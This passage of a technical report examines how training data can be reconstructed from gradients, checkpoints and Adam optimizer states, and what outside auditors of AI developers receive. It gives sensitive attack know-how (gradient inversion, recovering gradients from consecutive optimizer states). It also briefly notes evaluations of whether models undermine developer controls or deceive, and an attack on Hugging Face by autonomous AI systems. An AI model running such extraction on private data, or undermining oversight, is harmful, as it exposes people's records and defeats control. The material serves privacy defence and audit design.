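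In the "Muon" networks, Muon trained only the matrix between the two hidden layers, and SGD trained the input and output layers, so the experiment does not completely isolate Muon's effect. Adam's low scores are evidence of resistance only to this type of attack, not a formal guarantee of privacy.

These results are compatible with the proof that reconstruction fails without prior knowledge. The scores in the table come from attacks with no penalty on implausible images, but an attack can use prior knowledge in other ways. In their experiments, Refael and colleagues represented prior knowledge through the scale of the starting guesses. An attack that starts with values in roughly the right range already has some of the information it needs.

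All of these experiments used small image classifiers trained many thousands of times on the same few images. Large language models usually train with Adam and never come close to zero loss on their pretraining text, so there is little reason to expect that an auditor could use the stationarity equation to solve for their training data. For an auditor with one checkpoint of such a model, the membership tests and searches for memorised text described earlier are more promising.

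## Optimizer states

Under plain gradient descent, two checkpoints one step apart reveal the per-batch gradient. Most large models are trained with Adam, which makes the gradient much harder to work out from the weights alone. But a complete training checkpoint also contains Adam's two running averages, and an auditor who has them for two consecutive steps can calculate the gradient exactly.

### How Adam updates a weight

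For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of past gradients, called the first moment, and a running average $v$ of their squares, called the second moment. At step $t$, counting from 1, it updates both with the new gradient $g_t$:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

The decay rates $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are typically 0.9 and 0.999. Both averages start at zero, so Adam corrects them for being too small early in training, and then changes the weight:

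$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\left(\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} + \lambda w_t\right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and $\lambda$ is the weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. This version, called AdamW, applies the decay directly to the weights, so the decay does not enter the averages.

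Suppose that, late in training, a weight has $m = 0.20$ and $v = 0.25$, and its next gradient entry is 0.5. The new first moment is $0.9 \times 0.20 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.23$, and the second moment stays at 0.25. The bias corrections are negligible by then, so without weight decay the weight moves by $0.23/0.5 = 0.46$ times the learning rate.

### What the weights alone reveal

In that example, the new gradient supplied only 0.05 of the 0.23, and older gradients supplied the rest. Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ then removes most of the information about gradient size, because a weight whose gradients are always 100 times larger than another's moves about as far.

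The information loss is easiest to see at the first step, when there are no older gradients. In the two-weight model with gradient $(6, 2)$ and a learning rate of 0.05, plain gradient descent moves the weights from $(2, -1)$ to $(1.7, -1.1)$, while Adam moves them to $(1.95, -1.05)$. Adam lowers both weights by 0.05, so an attacker learns that both gradient entries were positive but not that one was three times the other.

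In *From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that reversing Adam over several steps requires intermediate states that a federated-learning server does not receive. Different training histories can also produce the same weight change. Their attack, NeuroImprint, avoids the problem by using an active server, which plants an extra component in the client's model. Each neuron in this component is designed to respond to at most one training example. No other example then mixes into Adam's averages for that neuron, and the signs of its weight changes are enough to identify many of the tokens.

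The attack targeted one of ten clients, which trained on 800 texts in 16 steps. The table shows how similar in meaning the recovered texts were to the originals, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Training texts | Qwen2-1.5B, SGD | Qwen2-1.5B, AdamW | Llama 3.2-3B, SGD | Llama 3.2-3B, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.997 | 0.830 | 0.992 | 0.817 |
| Wikipedia questions | 0.991 | 0.668 | 0.997 | 0.926 |
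| Clinical notes | 0.959 | 0.767 | 0.965 | 0.845 |
| School mathematics | 0.959 | 0.663 | 0.946 | 0.865 |

Across all the models tested, the attack recovered between 53% and 80% of the texts, with no consistent difference between the optimizers. AdamW made the recovered text less accurate but did not stop the attack. In one clinical note, the diagnoses and most drug names were still readable, but the date and time of death were garbled. A language model used to tidy up the text produced a fluent summary with the wrong date and time of death.

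*MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) also uses an active server, but against LoRA fine-tuning. After one Adam step, the attack recovered every token of 16-token texts and 78% of the tokens in 32-token texts, compared with 79% under SGD. *Gradient Inversion Attacks Beyond SGD* (ICML 2026) adapts gradient matching instead. The attacker adjusts made-up images until they would produce the observed Adam update, which works better than matching the update as if it were a gradient.

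### Two consecutive states

An auditor with complete checkpoints may have the intermediate states that Shi and colleagues' server lacks. Rearranging the formula for the first moment gives

$$g_t = \frac{m_t - \beta_1 m_{t-1}}{1-\beta_1}$$

If the decay rate is 0.9 and an entry of the first moment goes from 0.20 to 0.23, the gradient entry is $(0.23 - 0.18)/0.1 = 0.5$. The auditor doesn't need the learning rate or the weight decay. In the two-weight model, the first moment goes from zero to $(0.6, 0.2)$ at the first step, so multiplying by ten gives the gradient $(6, 2)$, which could not be read from the weights.

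The second moments provide a check, because $1000\,v_t - 999\,v_{t-1}$ should equal the square of the same gradient entry. They can't replace the first moments, since squaring removes the sign.

The earlier checkpoint also contains the weights at which the software computed the gradient, so the auditor is in the same position as one with a gradient log, and the same limits on batch size apply. In the training runs that *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026) examines, the software combines gradients across processors before updating the optimizer's averages. Optimizer states from such a run would reveal the average gradient over the full batch, but not the gradient from a single worker's smaller share, which is more exposed to inversion.

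That paper also counts the sample sequence, the order in which training draws its examples, as part of the saved state. The sequence need not contain any training text, but an auditor could use it to find which batches included the same record, and so which gradients to combine when attacking that record.

### One state and the next weights

Suppose the auditor has a complete checkpoint with averages $m$ and $v$, but only the weights from one step later. If the auditor knows the learning rate and weight decay, the change in a weight gives the size of Adam's step in learning rates, $u = (w_t - w_{t+1})/\eta - \lambda w_t$. Late in training, and ignoring $\epsilon$, the unknown gradient entry $g$ satisfies

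$$u = \frac{\beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g}{\sqrt{\beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2}}$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation, which has at most two solutions. With $m = 0.20$, $v = 0.25$ and $u = 0.46$, the solutions are 0.5 and about −4.18. The second would have moved the weight in the opposite direction, so the auditor can reject it. Both solutions can match the step's direction only if the step is larger than about 3.2 learning rates, which normally requires a gradient entry dozens of times larger than usual.

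The method fails at the first step of training. Both averages are then zero, and every positive gradient entry produces practically the same step.

An error in the learning rate also matters more than under plain gradient descent, where it only rescales the whole gradient. If the auditor assumed a rate 10% too low in this example, the recovered entry would be about 0.76 instead of 0.5. Other entries would change by different proportions, so the recovered gradient would point in the wrong direction.

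The weights from one step before the saved state add no information, because the auditor can compute them from the state by undoing that step. The auditor can therefore recover both gradients from two complete checkpoints that are two steps apart. They first undo the last step to find the intermediate weights, then solve the quadratic for the first gradient and use the first moments to get the second gradient.

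### A single state

Tang, Shpilevskiy and Lécuyer (2024), in *DP-AdamBC*, write the first moment as a weighted sum of all the gradients so far:

$$m_t = (1-\beta_1)\sum_{s=1}^{t}\beta_1^{\,t-s} g_s$$

With a decay rate of $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the first moment gives the latest batch's gradient a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, and the last ten together about 0.65. If the random variation in each batch is independent, averaging reduces its variance by a factor of $(1+\beta_1)/(1-\beta_1) = 19$. The first moment is therefore about as smooth as the gradient of a batch 19 times larger, and the gradients it combines were computed at slightly different model parameters.

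This is a serious obstacle to the span test on text, because the token limit again applies to all the batches combined. Even a batch from ten steps earlier has about a third of the latest batch's weight, so an attacker can't ignore it.

A checkpoint saved after the first step of fine-tuning is an exception if the developer started with the optimizer's averages at zero. The first moment is then exactly one tenth of the first batch's gradient, so the auditor can recover that gradient without another checkpoint.

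Another exception concerns parts of the model that rarely receive a gradient. *Delayed Optimizer-State Transport Shapes Short-Horizon Training Decisions* (2026) explains that the first moment retains a fading record of a single disturbance. Suppose a ReLU neuron fired only once, five steps ago, on the input $(2, -1, 3)$ with an error of 0.5. Its weight gradient was $(1, -0.5, 1.5)$ and its bias gradient was 0.5. The first moment now contains both, multiplied by $0.1 \times 0.9^5 \approx 0.059$. Dividing the weight values by the bias value cancels that factor and recovers the input $(2, -1, 3)$. Dividing the weight changes by the bias change would give only $(1, -1, 1)$.

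The auditor could also work out when the neuron fired, because the second moment $v$ decays more slowly than the first moment $m$. After $k$ steps without firing, the ratio $m^2/v$ is $10 \times 0.811^k$, so a ratio of 3.5 means the neuron fired five steps earlier.

Text models have a similar weakness in the embedding layer, which gives each token its own row of weights. If the output layer has separate weights, a token's row receives a gradient only when the token occurs in the input. The row's second moment stays at zero until then, and afterwards takes tens of thousands of steps to fade to zero. A checkpoint from a fine-tuning run that trains the embeddings could therefore show which tokens occurred in the private data, including rare ones such as parts of unusual names, but not their order.

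### Rounding, clipping and missing steps

The formula for consecutive states is $g_t = 10\,m_t - 9\,m_{t-1}$, so rounding errors in the two first moments can combine into an error 19 times larger. This hardly matters with 32-bit numbers, where the worst error in the example would be about 0.0000001. In bfloat16, the stored values would be about 0.2002 and 0.2305, and the formula would give 0.503. The worst possible error is about 0.009, which is small next to 0.5 but larger than a gradient entry of 0.005.

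*Guarded Compression of Adam Optimizer State with Shared-Gradient Bounds* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes checkpoints that store each average in 8 bits. The format divides the first moments into blocks of 256 and rounds each value to one of 127 evenly spaced levels on each side of zero. The rounding error can reach 0.4% of the largest value in the block, so the error in the recovered gradient could reach 7.5% of that value.

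Errors in the second moment also affect the quadratic method. When Zhang and colleagues applied a standard 8-bit format to a million weights of a trained language model, the next step changed by more than 1% of a learning rate for 2,469 of them, and by 12.9% in the worst case. An error that large would shift the recovered gradient in the numerical example by about 0.65, which is more than its true value. The weights must be precise too, because bfloat16 can round away a small step completely.

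Clipping is less of an obstacle. Developers often shrink the whole per-batch gradient when its length exceeds a threshold, before it enters the averages. The auditor then recovers a shorter gradient that points in the same direction, and the exact attacks need only the direction. Some forms of gradient matching also compare only direction, and *GI-NAS* (2024) describes an attack that estimates how a client altered its gradient. Uniform shrinking would not stop methods that ignore length, although Sami and colleagues found that clipping gradients to 1 defeated their attack and suggest it as a defence.

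The spacing of checkpoints is a much bigger obstacle. After 100 steps, the old first moment contributes only 0.003% of its original value to the new one, so subtracting it achieves almost nothing. Two complete checkpoints give three equations for each weight, one for the weight itself and one for each of its two moments, which is far too few to solve for 100 gradient entries. Zhang and colleagues saved their own language models after 3,125, 15,625 and 31,250 steps.

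An attacker could try to simulate the missing steps. *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022) did this for clients that take several steps before reporting, and in some settings recovered more than half of their images, compared with 10% for earlier methods. An auditor could start the simulation from the saved averages and compare its final averages with those saved at the end, which would rule out more wrong guesses. But simulation is slow, and Xia and colleagues' faster method treats the weight difference as an average of gradients, which is wrong for Adam.

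Some systems don't save the whole model at once. *LayerCheck* (2026) saves each layer's weights and averages together, but may save different layers at different steps. An auditor would need two consecutive saves of the same layer to recover its gradient. The span test on text uses gradients from two attention layers, which would have to come from the same batch.

### From algebra to an attack

It follows directly from Adam's definition that a gradient can be recovered from two consecutive states. However, no published attack appears to have reconstructed training data from saved Adam states, so nobody has shown how well the whole procedure works on a large model with real rounding and realistic batches. If the states are consecutive and precise, the results should be similar to those for a logged gradient. Results for a single state or widely spaced states are much less certain.

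*Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues, 2022) shows that running averages can help an attacker, but it does not test optimizer states, because its clients trained with SGD without momentum. Its "momentum", which can be mistaken for Adam's, refers to the running averages of batch statistics that image models keep for batch normalization. Each new batch has a weight of 0.1 in these averages, as in Adam's first moment. The attack reconstructed a chest X-ray from a client with only one image, but failed when it ignored the changes in the averages. It did not recover identifiable images from clients with eight or more images.

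Habani and colleagues found that Adam-trained models resist reconstruction, but their finding concerns the final weights. A developer who also gives an auditor the optimizer state releases information that those weights don't contain, so the finding doesn't settle whether reconstruction is possible in that case.

Differentially private training protects optimizer states when the software updates Adam's averages with the noisy gradients of DP-SGD, because the averages then depend on the private data only through those gradients. Tang and colleagues prove that their private version of Adam has the same privacy guarantee as DP-SGD with the same settings. An auditor who subtracted consecutive first moments would recover the noisy gradient, which the developer can already release under that guarantee.

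## What auditors receive in practice and how to judge each item

Outside evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and OpenAI has agreed to let some of them query checkpoints from the middle of training. There is no public confirmation that either company gives them per-batch gradients or optimizer states. For now, gradient inversion is mostly a concern for data that auditors may request next, particularly if they want to verify how a developer trained a model.

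### Proposed levels of access

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. That can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the Code doesn't define these standards in technical terms. Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels in January 2026 to match them:

- **Access Level 1 (best practice):** The evaluator can query the model, its checkpoints and a version without safety training, and learns which topics the training data covered.
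- **Access Level 2 (state of the art):** The evaluator can also fine-tune the model, see the probabilities of possible next tokens, and read a detailed description of the company's own tests.
- **Access Level 3 (more innovative):** The evaluator also gets gradients, activations and a detailed breakdown of the training data.

The match with the Code is the researchers' own interpretation. They also wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model, so Level 3 was a proposal rather than existing practice. None of the levels includes optimizer states or a log of training gradients, unless such a log is what the researchers meant by "training signals", their ambiguous description of gradient access.

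The Code may go further than these levels on training data. Charnock and colleagues read one of its appendices as requiring companies to give evaluation teams the training data when the risk and the type of test warrant it. Auditors with that access would not need to reconstruct the data from gradients.

A second framework focuses on security. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts for *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, which they wrote for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google. Their matrix rates the severity of seven security risks for each of six types of access. It covers closed models and independent evaluators, but not government regulators.

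The matrix separates access to a model's internals from access to its training data, which matches the distinction between gradients computed on chosen inputs and gradients logged during training. But the framework's definition of white-box access includes both the weights and the training data, so an access agreement should list each item by name.

### Access at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators use Anthropic's equipment and offices and have access similar to that of the company's own risk-assessment teams. That description doesn't show whether they can load checkpoints or compute gradients. They may well be able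 to load checkpoints, since ByteDance's figures show that a developer's own staff routinely load them for evaluation.

OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will work with the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which assessors may receive checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on what each assessment needs.

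Apollo Research, which studies whether models work covertly against their developers, has published the broadest list of what auditors receive. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. One of their questions is whether training rewarded the model for undermining its developers' controls. To investigate this, they will receive selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of changes OpenAI made during training.

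METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. METR can sample outputs from checkpoints and read rollouts, which are records of the model's attempts at tasks during training. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its work seems most likely to involve gradients, but the published terms that Mowshowitz quotes mention only "model internals".

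The fourth assessor, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, has narrower access. The lab's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. Transluce will see the models' unedited reasoning and many transcripts from training runs. The terms do not list weights, gradients or checkpoints, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

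| Assessor and company | Gradients | Checkpoints | Training records |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Not public | Selected checkpoints | Relevant data and records of changes to training |
| METR at OpenAI | Not public | Can sample outputs | Rollouts and monitoring records from one run |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not public | Not public | Not public |
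| Transluce at OpenAI | Not listed | Not listed | Transcripts from training runs |

Access terms that mention checkpoints may not include the weight files. An assessor who can only sample a checkpoint's outputs can't subtract one set of weights from another. METR's terms at OpenAI describe sampling access only, while Apollo Research's could mean either sampling or files.

Several of these assessors will read training material directly, so inversion could give them new information only about records that OpenAI doesn't show them, such as omitted user conversations.

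Public debate about these arrangements has mostly concerned other kinds of access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that the assessments are narrow in scope, that few assessors can talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

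### The gradient risks that the frameworks name

Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator with gradients and activations could reverse-engineer the model. They cite work on recovering internal parameters, embedding layers and weights, including Milli and colleagues' study of small networks. The concern is reasonable if the auditor doesn't already have the weights, although known attacks on large transformers recover only some of them. Charnock and colleagues do not mention gradient inversion or argue from federated learning that an auditor's gradients would expose training examples.

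The seven risks in the RUSI framework are model theft, reconstruction of a model's capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after an evaluation ends. "Accidental exposure" may include exposure of private training records, but no category specifically covers reconstructing them.

The companies' stated reasons for secrecy are also largely commercial. Anthropic gives computing and training information as examples of what it can't publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was trying to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

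A company concerned mainly about trade secrets has some reason to limit gradient queries from an auditor who lacks the weights. Checkpoint files deserve more attention than these frameworks suggest. If a company interpreted "model checkpoints" in Access Level 1 as complete files, it would give its least trusted evaluators weight differences and possibly optimizer states.

### Verifying a training run

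An auditor who wants to check a developer's account of its training has the strongest reason to ask for complete checkpoints. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to do this in *Proof-of-Learning*. They wanted a model's creator to be able to prove ownership after a theft, and a company that outsources training to be able to check that the work was done honestly. The method has three steps:

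1. During training, the developer regularly saves checkpoints and records which examples and settings it used between them.
2. The verifier picks some of the intervals, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, and repeats the training steps on the recorded examples.
3. The verifier compares the result with the next saved checkpoint. Small differences are normal, because processors can round the same calculation differently, but a large one suggests that the record is false.

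With Adam, the second step requires the optimizer state. If the verifier restarted Adam's averages from zero, the repeated steps would differ from the originals, and a genuine record would appear false.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a scheme meant to help a government or treaty partner check whether a developer trained on prohibited data, or used more data and computing power than it declared. In this scheme, called proof of training data, the developer hands over a transcript containing the data, the training code and a series of checkpoints. The verifier can replay parts of the run, and can also use the fact that a model temporarily does better on examples it has just seen. If a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the examples that supposedly came just before it, the transcript is suspect.

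A verifier that has both the checkpoints and the examples used between them learns nothing more from gradient inversion. The risk arises when a developer compromises by handing over all the checkpoints but the data for only a few intervals. The verifier could then try to reconstruct the data for the other intervals, and would have the optimizer states to help.

A developer can avoid this by first giving the verifier a cryptographic hash of every checkpoint and batch. A hash is a short fingerprint that commits the developer to a file's contents without revealing them. If records are small or predictable, the developer should add secret random data before hashing, so that the verifier can't guess a record and check the guess against the hash. The verifier then chooses intervals at random, and the developer reveals only the checkpoints and data for those intervals.

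Sampling can miss a small deception. If 5% of the intervals in a long run are false, and replay exposes any false interval, 60 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. That chance falls to 6% if only one interval in 1,000 is false. Sampling could therefore expose a developer who secretly trained on a large forbidden dataset, but probably not one who inserted a single harmful batch.

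### Safeguards and their cost to the audit

**On-site computation** keeps the weights and gradients on the developer's machines. Transluce's staff will work this way, on devices that OpenAI provides. Charnock and colleagues also suggest temporary accounts, logs of what evaluators do, and access only to the information each evaluator needs.

Working on site doesn't prevent inversion if auditors can run any program they choose, because they can run the attack there. A limit on the size of exported files would stop an auditor from taking the gradient of a model with 175 billion weights, which is about 350 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, but it wouldn't stop them from taking 16 reconstructed messages of 200 tokens each, which might take up less than 20 kilobytes. A developer that gives auditors access to training gradients also needs to control which calculations they can run, or review what they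 take away.

This arrangement makes the auditor less independent. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions, though Transluce can publish a list of the requests that OpenAI refused. Other researchers may also be unable to repeat a test on a model they can't obtain. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said reproducing a test may require the model's weights.

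**Wider spacing between checkpoints** mixes more data into each weight difference. The developer should measure the spacing by the amount of new data, because repeated training on the same few records can leave them recoverable even after hundreds of steps. In pretraining, a single batch already far exceeds the limit of the span test on text, so wider spacing adds little protection against that attack. Wider spacing also makes it harder for the auditor to tell exactly when a behaviour appeared.

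Withholding intermediate checkpoints altogether would weaken an audit much more. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the causes of recent incidents, including an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems. The problem had arisen much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally long before releasing it. Letting auditors query earlier checkpoints without receiving the files keeps most of the benefit for behavioural tests, but not for methods that examine the model's internals.

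**Withholding optimizer states** is usually the easiest safeguard. An auditor doesn't need them to run a model, compute gradients on chosen inputs or fine-tune it with a new optimizer. Replaying part of the original run requires them, but the developer can do that on its own machines while the auditor watches.

**Summaries** such as rounded gradient norms can show whether training was stable. The auditor has to trust the developer's calculation or recompute a random selection on site, and can't use the summaries to investigate a question that nobody anticipated. For questions about the training data, a controlled search of the data may be better than any gradient. Charnock and colleagues include such a search among their fullest options for sharing information. To find out whether a certain document was in the training set, searching the set is much more reliable than a membership test, if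 the developer has supplied the complete set.

### Judging each item

Before sharing an item, a developer should check whether it contains a gradient computed on data the auditor hasn't seen, or would let the auditor calculate one. The table applies to large language models.

| Item | Is there a target gradient? | Attack to test | Proportionate safeguard | Cost to the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
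| Gradients on chosen inputs, through an interface | No, if the auditor supplied everything in the calculation | Weight recovery and membership inference | Separate batches and a limit on queries | Large searches take longer |
| Gradients on chosen inputs, with the weights | No | None beyond those on the weights | None for the gradients | None |
| Final weights | No | Extraction of memorised text and membership inference | Test for memorisation first; on-site use if private text leaks | Results are harder to reproduce elsewhere |
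| Base and final weights | Only a sum over all of fine-tuning | Comparison of losses under the two models; estimates of the data mixture | On-site comparison if private text leaks | The auditor depends on the developer's machines |
| Spaced checkpoints | Only an approximate one | Inversion of the weight difference, especially if the data repeat | Wider spacing, or queries without files | Less precise timing; fewer tests of the internals |
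| Consecutive checkpoints, weights only | Yes under plain SGD; hard to recover under Adam | Inversion of the recovered gradient | Wider spacing, or replay on site | No independent study of single steps |
| Optimizer states | Yes, if two are consecutive; usually a blend of many batches if there is only one | Gradient recovery followed by inversion; a search for rarely updated weights | Withhold them and replay on site | No independent replay |
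| Per-batch gradients | Yes | Direct inversion | Norms and other summaries, or differentially private gradients | Fewer questions the auditor can investigate, or noisier answers |

A developer should judge each new request together with everything the auditor already has, because items can reveal more in combination. For example, one optimizer state and the weights from the next step can together reveal a gradient, though neither normally would alone.

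### A worked case

Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model on 20,000 conversations between patients and nurses. Each conversation has 200 tokens, each batch has 16 conversations, and the model's layers are 4,096 wide. Training makes three passes over the data with Adam, or 3,750 steps, and the company saves a complete checkpoint every 100 steps. An auditor finds that the finished model sometimes recommends dangerous doses, though the base model did not. To find out when this began and which conversations caused it, the auditor asks for the base and final weights, all the saved checkpoints, and a complete checkpoint from every step around the time the problem started.

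The company should start with the final model, because a model may have memorised many of the conversations after three training passes. The company can test this by prompting the model with the openings of some conversations and using the base model to help pick the most likely continuations. If the model produces private text, the auditor should use both models on site.

The company can help the auditor find out when the problem began without handing over any checkpoint files, by running the auditor's dosage questions on all 37 saved checkpoints and returning the answers. Suppose the dangerous advice first appears between steps 800 and 900. Those 100 steps cover 1,600 different conversations, or 320,000 tokens, about 78 times the layer width, so the exact span test on text would not work even if the auditor had the weights from both ends. An approximate attack might still recover something,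 which is a reason to return answers instead of files.

The request for complete checkpoints from every step is the dangerous one. Two consecutive optimizer states would let the auditor compute the exact gradient of a batch with 3,200 tokens, fewer than the width of 4,096. If the numbers were precise enough, the auditor might be able to read all 16 conversations.

The company can instead load the complete checkpoint from step 800 on its own machines, repeat the next 100 steps, and run the dosage questions at points the auditor chooses. If the problem appears at a single step and then persists, the auditor can find that step in seven rounds by halving the interval each time. Both sides should check that the replay ends very close to the saved checkpoint from step 900. The company should give the auditor a hash of that checkpoint before the replay starts, so it can't substitute another one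 afterwards.

The change would more likely be gradual, so the auditor might only narrow it down to ten steps, which used 160 conversations. The auditor would then need to know what those conversations contain. The company could remove the names and let the auditor read them on site, if the patients' consent and the law allow it. This would disclose 0.8% of the conversations, and the company would know which ones. If the auditor can't lawfully read them, a clinician inside the company could check all 160 for dosage errors, along with a random set from other steps for comparison. The auditor would have to rely on the clinician's judgement, but could test it by adding some invented conversations with known errors.
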